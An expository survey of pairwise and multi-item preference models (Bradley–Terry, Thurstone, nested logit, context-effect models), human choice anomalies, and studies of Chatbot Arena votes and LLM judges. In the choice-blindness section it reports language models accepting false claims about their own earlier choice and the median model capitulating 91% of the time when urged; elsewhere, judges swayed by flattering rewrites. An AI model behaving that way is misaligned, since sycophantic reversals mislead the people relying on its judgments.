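Under the product rule, if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model follows this rule because its log-odds are differences between scores, and those differences add up. Researchers can test the product rule with pairwise comparisons, but they need choices from larger sets to test Luce's choice axiom.

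In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample involving two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which half of all travelers prefer red buses to blue ones, and travelers also split evenly between the red buses of companies A and B.

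| Choice | Blue | Red, company A | Red, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue against one red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, under Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All three, if travelers keep to their favorite color | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Travelers split evenly between any two of the buses, so the axiom gives all three equal shares. It therefore predicts that two thirds of travelers will take a red bus, although only half prefer red. Checking the pairwise rates would not reveal this mismatch, because three even splits satisfy the product rule exactly.

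If one near-copy is better than the other, the problem also appears in pairwise comparisons. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an older, hypothetical example about soft drinks. Half the customers want a cola, and half want a lemon-lime drink such as 7-Up. Those who want a cola choose Pepsi over Coke 98% of the time. 7-Up ties with both Pepsi and Coke, so by the product rule Pepsi should tie with Coke, but Pepsi wins by 49 to 1. Adding Pepsi to a choice between Coke and 7-Up also changes the odds between those two from even to 50 to 1 in favor of 7-Up.

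The Normal RUM gives each item its own variance, but it still can't reproduce this example even approximately. For Pepsi to beat Coke easily while both colas nearly tie with 7-Up and Sprite, the lemon-lime drinks must have much larger spreads than the colas. But with such large spreads and similar means, 7-Up and Sprite would nearly tie with each other too. To fit the example, the model would have to let the values of the two colas rise and fall together.

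### The similarity, attraction and compromise effects

Researchers have named three ways in which a new item can change people's choices between A and B.

| Effect | New item | Result | Can a random utility model represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A near-copy of A | A loses more than its proportional share | Yes, with correlated noise |
| Attraction | An item that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B | A's share rises | No |
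| Compromise | An extreme item that leaves A in the middle | A gains relative to B | Only if A's own share does not rise |

The last column depends on regularity, the condition that adding an item never increases another item's share of choices. Regularity holds if each person picks the item they value most and those values don't depend on which other items are offered, because a new item can then only take choices away from the others.

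Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak tested proportionality and regularity in 1963 by asking people to choose among gambles, some of them very similar. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports that proportionality failed, as the similarity effect predicts, but regularity held.

Huber and colleagues then found a way to make people's choices violate regularity. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, brands of photographic film and television sets, each described by two attributes. For example, one beer was 80 cents cheaper than another, which scored 20 points higher for quality. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer that cost the same as the first but had a lower quality score. This decoy was still cheaper than the second beer. Few students chose a decoy, but adding one increased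 the share who chose the item that dominated it, from 44% to 66% for one car.

This is the attraction effect. It was much weaker when 93 of the students repeated the choices two weeks later without the decoys. The average share of the favored items was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students who repeated their earlier answers.

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) demonstrated the effect with real products from a catalog. When 60 people chose between an Emerson microwave oven and a Panasonic, 43% took the Panasonic. Another 60 people could also choose a larger Panasonic with a much smaller discount. Only 13% took it, but the share choosing the first Panasonic rose to 60%. The increase was significant at the 0.05 level on a one-tailed test but would narrowly miss that level on a two-tailed one.

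In the same paper, Simonson and Tversky demonstrated the compromise effect with Minolta cameras. People split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When a $470 camera was also offered, 57% chose the $240 camera and the rest divided about equally between the other two. Simonson and Tversky attribute this to extremeness aversion, in which people compare the items on offer with one another and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. The middle camera has only small disadvantages, whereas the cheapest has much lower quality than the best and the best costs much more than the cheapest.

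The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% could be due to chance, since these experiments had between 100 and 220 participants. The change in its odds against the cheapest camera, from even to more than 2.5 to 1, is harder to explain that way. As with Debreu's buses, differences in taste could change these odds even if every individual is consistent, but here nearly everyone who chose the $470 camera would have to prefer the $170 one to the $240 one, which seems unlikely.

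### Why votes between near-copies are more one-sided

A version of the similarity effect also occurs when people compare only two items. The choice between a red bus and a blue one depends much on taste in color, which varies from person to person. If both buses are red, people choose based on the few remaining differences, such as cleanliness, and mostly agree about those. Votes between near-copies should therefore be more one-sided than the two items' results against other items imply.

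Thurstone's law of comparative judgment includes a term for this, the correlation r between a judge's impressions of two items. Suppose all items have the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the impressions of A and B then has variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r), so

P(A > B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σ√(2(1 − r))))

If A's typical value is half a standard deviation above B's, A wins 64% of the time when r is 0, 69% when r is 0.5 and 87% when r is 0.9. The more noise the two items share, the more of it cancels out, and the more often the better item wins. Compared with a pair whose correlation is r₀, the gap between A and B counts as if it were k times as large, where

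k = √((1 − r₀) / (1 − r))

Votes between near-copies can still be close, because the gap between the two items is often small. The prediction is only that these votes will be less close than votes between two unrelated items with the same gap.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested language models as judges by rewriting the less preferred of two answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. Side-by-side comparison seems to give small differences of style more weight. People may not react as strongly as these models did.

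### Related models on Chatbot Arena

Language models come in families of near-copies, which makes the votes on Chatbot Arena a good place to test the prediction. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted every pair of models into one of four groups: two versions of the same model, two sizes from the same generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

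log-odds that A beats B = k × (u_A − u_B)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1, and each other group has its own k. The data include 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, after leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
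| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The multipliers are larger for more closely related models, as the correlated-noise model predicts. If unrelated models share no noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between two versions. That multiplier has a modest effect on win rates, raising a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%.

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues made this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times those implied by the shared opponents, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that the product rule requires. The ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for models from the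 same lab. This check doesn't depend on fitting the multipliers.

The size of the effect for versions depends on how one treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models.

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modeled, excluding "both are bad" | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
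| All ties modeled | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each tie counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Every multiplier stays above 1 when the model includes all ties, but the amount by which the multiplier for versions exceeds 1 falls by almost half. Counting a tie as half a win moves the win rate towards 50% and so lowers the multipliers of pairs that tie often.

Timing could also have produced a false effect, because Arena shows new models very often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, and voters' standards may change over time. Giving each model a separate score for every week hardly changed the multipliers. Unrelated models that joined within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared launch date doesn't make votes more one-sided.

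A later set of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, from April to July 2025, agrees with the first result but supports it less firmly, because it has only a thirteenth as many votes. Among pairs with at least 30 decisive votes, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which together differ significantly from 1. With the earlier minimum of 50 votes, they were 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16, but the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37, and the other two intervals start at 1.01 and 1.00.

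Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measures of how similar two models' answers were. In both sets of votes, similar wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did. Wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 votes, but the labels still added information in the 2024 votes.

The cause of the effect is less clear. A voter may notice the few differences between two similar answers, as Thurstone's model suggests. Or two related models may both be good at code and weak at poetry, so the type of question affects their results against other models more than their results against each other. Differences in voters' tastes would work the same way. Controlling for 20 broad topics did not remove the effect, but Arena visitors judge each question only once, so the data can't fully separate these explanations.

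The correction barely changes the order of the leaderboard. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, it moves models by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most. No two versions or sizes of a model swap places, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models and so determine most of the scores. The predicted odds between related models change more. On held-back votes, the ordinary log-odds were about 9% too close to even, so a predicted 60% should have been about 61%. When the researchers applied the 2024 multipliers to the 2025 votes, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

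A lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, 1,000 direct votes estimated the win rate with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. The same number of votes against other models gave an error of 3.0 points, and tripling the number of votes reduced the error only to 2.7 points.

### Choices among three answers

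Arena shows two answers at a time, so its votes can test only the product rule. To test Luce's axiom itself, Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges instead of people. Four judges compared answers by eight models to 200 questions. Each judge picked the best of three answers, two from related models and one from an unrelated model. Each judge also chose from sets in which another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the two related models.

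Under Luce's axiom, this replacement should not affect the odds between the two remaining answers. But the outsider's odds against a model were about 10% higher when the third answer came from that model's relative, which is the similarity effect. When the researchers compared choices separately for each question, the increase fell to about 3%, with an interval that included zero, and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Much of the overall effect may therefore arise because related models do well on the same questions.

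In PRISM, a data set of human ratings, 1,396 participants rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. After adjusting for each model's average rating, the correlation between ratings of two answers was 0.50 when the answers came from versions of the same model and 0.14 when they came from unrelated models. These correlations are more direct evidence of shared noise than a multiplier estimated from win rates. However, the data included only two pairs of versions, and participants' choices showed a clear similarity effect for only one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

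### What pairwise data cannot identify

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that it is impossible to estimate every correlation from pairwise comparisons, however many there are. For any Thurstone model with correlated noise and at least three items, infinitely many other combinations of means, variances and correlations give exactly the same pairwise rates.

The model has more unknowns than the pairwise rates can determine. For ten items, it has 9 free means and 44 free variances and correlations, after fixing the origin and unit of the scale and removing noise that affects all the items equally. That makes 53 unknowns, but ten items have only 45 pairwise rates.

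Choices among three items provide the missing information. Suppose a blue bus and two red ones have equal means and equal variances, and only the two red buses have correlated values. Every pair is even whatever the correlation, but the three-way choices differ:

| Correlation between the red buses | Each pairwise rate | Blue chosen from three | Each red bus chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
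| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that choices of the best item from every set of three determine every mean, variance and correlation, up to the arbitrary scale. Complete rankings contain this information too. Researchers could therefore use the sushi survey to learn whether people's values for fatty tuna and tuna rise and fall together, but only if they don't first split the rankings into pairs. Bakshi and colleagues avoided the problem by using information from outside the votes. They assumed that all pairs with the same relation had the same multiplier, which left only three extra numbers to estimate.

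### Models that allow for context

Several models relax Luce's axiom, at very different costs.

| Model | What it adds to Bradley–Terry | Parameters for ten items | What pairwise data leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | – | 9 | Whether the axiom holds in larger sets |
| Nested logit | Shared noise within groups chosen in advance | 9, plus one per group | Whether its predictions for larger sets are right |
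| Thurstone with free correlations | Shared noise between any items | 53 | The correlations |
| Context-dependent utilities | An influence of each item on every other | 89, or 40 in a two-dimensional version | How a third item changes a choice |
| Blade-chest, two dimensions | Advantages against particular opponents | 40 | The individual parameters |
| Salient features | Attention to the features that differ most | One per feature | Whether people really select features this way |

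The nested logit is the simplest extension. It puts similar items in a group, or nest, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Between two items in the same nest, the log-odds are the score difference divided by λ, so the multiplier k in the Arena study is 1/λ. In a larger set, the model first compares the nest as a whole with the other items. If two red buses and a blue one have equal scores, the red nest has a weight of 2^λ and the blue bus a weight of 1. With λ = 1, blue gets one third of the choices, as under Luce's axiom, and as λ approaches 0 its share approaches one half. A multiplier of 1.37 means a λ of 0.73, which would give blue 37.6%. The researcher must choose the nests in advance, and the model can't represent the attraction effect because it is a random utility model.

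Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do not assume regularity. In their model, an item's utility is the sum of the influences of all the other items in the set, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to that utility. Suppose A and B have no influence on each other, so each gets 50% of the choices when only those two are available. A decoy D adds 1 to A's utility and nothing to B's, while A reduces D's utility by 3 and B reduces it by 1. With all three available, the utilities of A, B and D are 1, 0 and −4, so A gets 73% of the choices, B gets 27%, and D gets almost none.

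This model needs 89 parameters for ten items, and the count grows with the square of the number of items. A smaller version gives each item two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other items and one for how they influence it. With two numbers in each list, a hundred items need 400 parameters instead of 9,899.

Seshadri and colleagues proved that neither version can be identified if every choice comes from a set of the same size. For example, if people offered A, B and C choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the full model still allows any pairwise rates. With pairwise data alone, the full model can match every observed rate exactly, but it cannot predict the rate for a pair that nobody has compared. Rankings are more useful because a complete ranking is a series of choices from sets of decreasing size. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander later used this fact to fit the model to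 the sushi survey and the NASCAR races.

The 2019 paper strongly rejected Luce's axiom on surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to the shops, and the new model predicted held-out choices better than the standard one. But the people surveyed had different options. Someone without a car probably differs from a car owner in other ways too, so some of the apparent influence of the options may come from differences between the people.

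DeepHalo extends the model to influences from combinations of items. The attraction effect is then a positive influence from one item (the decoy), the similarity effect is a negative influence from one item (the near-copy), and the compromise effect is a positive influence that needs two items together (the two extremes). With ten items, a separate influence for every combination would take 4,097 parameters. DeepHalo instead calculates influences from the items' features with a neural network and limits how many items can act together. Using features also lets it predict choices among new items.

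Most of the improvement seems to come from single items. On the shopping trips, a model with influences from single items assigned held-out choices about 17% more probability on average than the standard model, and DeepHalo added about another 4%. Limiting DeepHalo to combinations of two other items barely changed how well it fitted these data.

Blade-chest models, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, apply only to pairs. Each item has a list of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for defense (the chest). The log-odds that A beats B are the dot product of A's blade and B's chest minus the dot product of B's blade and A's chest. This allows cycles like rock–paper–scissors. Seshadri and colleagues showed that the smaller version of their own model becomes a blade-chest model when restricted to pairs. Different blades and chests can therefore give the same win rates,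 so researchers shouldn't interpret the individual numbers. On the Arena votes, a related model with four parameters per language model barely improved predictions of held-out votes, while the six-parameter correction for family relations and ties improved them in every test.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume instead that people have one overall ranking but compare two items using only the few features on which the items differ most. Each feature has a fixed weight. Suppose three laptops have the following scores, all three features have equal weight, and the judge uses only the feature with the largest difference.

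| Laptop | Speed | Screen | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A tends to beat B on speed, B tends to beat C on screen, and C tends to beat A on battery. These pairwise choices form a cycle, although a judge who considered every feature would rank C > B > A. The model has only one weight per feature, however many items there are, but researchers have to measure the features and assume a rule for which ones people notice. Pairwise data can identify the weights only if the comparisons together involve enough different combinations of features.

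Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact the outlines of US legislative districts are. They estimated the weights from 5,150 pairwise comparisons, ranked the districts using all 27 features, and compared the result with people's rankings of longer lists. On six of the seven test sets, the model's rankings agreed with people's rankings better than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same features. On one set, the average Kendall tau correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for Bradley–Terry. On comparisons of shoes, for which no full rankings were available, the model predicted choices no better than Bradley–Terry.

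In the district data, twenty pairs of districts appeared both in pairwise comparisons and in longer lists. For four of these pairs, most people chose one district as more compact when they saw only the two, but most of those who ranked a longer list put the other higher.

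## Judgments that depend on how and when people are asked

People can reverse the order of two items when only the question changes. In a preference reversal, they choose one option but put a higher value on the other. Some psychologists conclude from such cases that people often have no stored ranking and instead form one while they answer.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

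| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair of imaginary bets. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The table gives the results for six pairs.

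| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. The opposite reversal was rare. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money after careful instruction, and the figure was still 56%.

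In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one of these students chose the safer bet all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell this student the riskier bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safer one, buy that back for 400, and repeat the cycle for a profit of 150 points a round. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this scheme, and two refused to change anything.

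Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that reversals happen because people pricing a bet start from the prize, which is also a sum of money, and then adjust down too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning. Later experiments support this explanation. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the average reversal disappeared when people valued each bet by naming an equivalent chance of winning instead of an amount of cash.

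Few reversals are individual cycles of the kind described earlier, although they look similar. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between each bet and an amount of cash between the prices they had given the two bets. Suppose someone prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, but would rather have $5 than the riskier bet. That person's choices are consistent, and the $6 price is too high. About 10% of the reversals involved a cycle of choices, and nearly two thirds came from overpricing only the riskier bet.

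In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for 13 possible flaws, but they still found reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few people who rank things for a researcher work under such conditions.

### Stored preferences, constructed preferences and noise

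Slovic argued that when options are complex, important or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than looking them up on a master list. The standard models treat a ranking as a noisy reading of fixed values. If the method of asking changes the values, each method needs its own set of values. In the 1971 experiment, students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Asking more students would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

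This dependence is a greater problem for preferences than for questions with a true order. A poorly worded question can make people worse at ranking pictures by their number of dots, but the correct ranking stays the same.

Noise is the main alternative explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with a model in which a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet. Under the model, everyone reports the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Fitting this model to the first experiment gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

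But that model assumes the same error rates whichever bet a person prefers. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. In the weakest version of their model, a person with a stable preference only has to favor the same bet more than half the time, both when choosing and when pricing. Suppose 10% of students prefer the safer bet, choosing it 90% of the time and pricing it higher 75% of the time. The other 90% prefer the riskier bet, pricing it higher 95% of the time but choosing it only 53% of the time.

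| | 1971 results | Stable preferences with this noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer, priced safer higher | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Chose riskier, priced riskier higher | 45.9% | 45.6% |

Stable preferences can therefore reproduce the famous result almost exactly, but only if most of the students chose almost at random. This is doubtful, because the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

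O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments and found that only 20% differed significantly from what stable preferences allow, even under their strictest assumptions. They acknowledge that this kind of test has little power. With richer data, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. That result depends on assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. The method of asking seems to matter, but its effect is less predictable than the early experiments suggested.

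### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In experiments that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained in detail why they preferred the face they had rejected.

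In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted this design to comparisons of chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers, shown side by side in random order. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked the worker to explain the choice. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as the worker's selection. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and accepted the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none of their four.

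| Worker's explanation after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the answer the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. After that answer was swapped for another, the worker praised the replacement for accurately describing the morning star as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon.

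The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data. The swap came after the worker had chosen, so the original choice was still on record, and ordinary annotation platforms don't swap answers. Many workers also seem to have remembered something, since explanations that fitted the original answer were more common than explanations that fitted the swapped one, and 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that people are not strongly attached to these choices, but Wu did not test whether they would choose differently a second time.

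Wu then tested 15 language models as judges. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and was then calmly told that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Removing the explanation from the conversation made four models much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user instead described the first choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

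The last experiment measured the effect of wrong labels on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give each answer a score. Wu took a set of 160,800 comparisons, reversed a share of the labels chosen at random, and trained two sizes of model. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's. Yet with 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

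Much of this contrast is expected. If 70% of people prefer A to B and a researcher reverses a random 20% of their answers, A still wins 62% of the time. Random reversals move every rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score gaps without changing which answer is ahead. Errors concentrated on close pairs do more harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest gaps. People's choices are probably also least stable on close pairs.

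### Answers that may not record a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotations record no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people form when asked, mistakes caused by the task, and genuine preferences.

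In two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same person sometimes scored identical or very similar material more than once. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one participant gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms, most differences were smaller, with 71% of repeat scores within 15 points of each other and 17% more than 30 points apart.

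Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, because someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The strongest reply is that an unsteady preference can still be informative. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a random utility model can represent it exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. Their objection is that the same 75% could come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers:

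| Annotator | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Weak preference for A, drawn to the first answer | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| No preference, drawn to the first answer | 75% | 25% | 50% |

If the researcher always shows A first, the annotator with no preference can't be distinguished from the one with a weak preference for A. Randomizing the order makes it possible to tell them apart. The 75% reply is therefore sound when researchers randomize the features that shouldn't matter and the tendency persists on repetition. Under those conditions, people with no opinion add noise to a comparison but don't favor either item. The argument is stronger against scores like those in PRISM and PluriHarms, where a person with no opinion still has to pick a number.

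### Standards that rise over time

Another weakness of scores is that the standard behind them can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this with 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes on language models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The order of the models held steady. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over those seven months, a change of up to 1.9 points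 in either direction is within the 95% interval, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models.

In a simple model, a voter can start rejecting an answer they used to accept and still prefer it to another. Suppose a voter sees answers of quality 6 and 5 and accepts anything of at least 4. Both answers pass, and the voter prefers the first. If the voter's standard rises to 7, both fail, but the voter still prefers the first. Scores given in January and August can differ partly because the standard has changed. In a side-by-side comparison, the voter judges both items by the same standard, so the standard doesn't affect which one the voter prefers.

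Individual voters became stricter over time, so new voters with higher standards don't fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the estimated rise was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers' first votes also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, although the models had improved greatly.

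Harder questions could also have caused the rise, although it was still clear, at a smaller 1.30 points a month, for easy questions in English. The public records don't include the questions, so the researchers could control only for broad features such as language and difficulty. They identified voters by network address, but several people can share an address and one person can use several, so some of the apparent change within a voter may come from different people voting. The data come from one site whose visitors chose to compare chatbots, and they can't distinguish a higher standard from closer reading.

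Researchers who need absolute verdicts can correct for the drift by including unchanged items in every period. To correct a model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not involve that model, then subtracted it. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### The order in which items appear

A comparison made at one moment can still depend on how the items are laid out. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

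Written options can produce the opposite pattern. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari, in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), asked people on an online labor market to choose one of six descriptions, presented in random order. If position had no effect, each position would have received about 16.7% of the choices, but the first received 25.2% and the others between 13.9% and 17.3%. Garg and Johari suggest that up to 13% of people clicked the first description without reading any, and that many others stopped at the first one that seemed about right.

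Order may influence people less when they compare only two options. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second of two chatbot answers almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. The human figure is informative only if the voters saw the answers in the recorded order, because shuffling the answers afterwards would also produce 50%.

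Random order, which Mao and colleagues used for their puzzles and dots, prevents a lean from favoring particular items. But it doesn't remove every effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that a judge who leans towards one position looks less skilled than they are, even if every pair appears equally often in both orders. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first item, minus the share on which the judge picks the second. For items of similar quality,

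apparent sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

A judge who picks the first of two equally good items 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so their apparent sensitivity is 36% of its true value. Suppose that without this lean toward the first item, the judge would pick the better of two particular items 73% of the time. With the lean, the judge picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method that weights judges by skill would give this judge too little influence.

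Analysts can correct for a judge's position bias by recording the position of each item and estimating the bias as a separate parameter. Liu and colleagues tested their formula for the resulting loss of sensitivity on language models, and its predictions closely matched the actual loss for 15 of them. The same mathematics applies to a person with a position bias.

### Ratings, comparisons and full rankings

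Thurstone's followers have long held that people judge more reliably when they compare two items than when they score one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practicing lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, a language model wrote three documents from prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some documents against a detailed list of criteria and compared others in pairs.

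| | Scores against criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 54% | 67% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The comparisons also took less than half the time. The large difference in rank correlation comes partly from pooling, since combining judgments that are right 67% of the time soon gives a good order. The result doesn't apply to every kind of rating, because a lawyer giving one overall score might notice differences between two documents that a list of criteria can miss. The intended order is also only a stand-in for true quality.

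Among professional translators, the advantage was smaller. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in three ways. The table shows how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
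| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |

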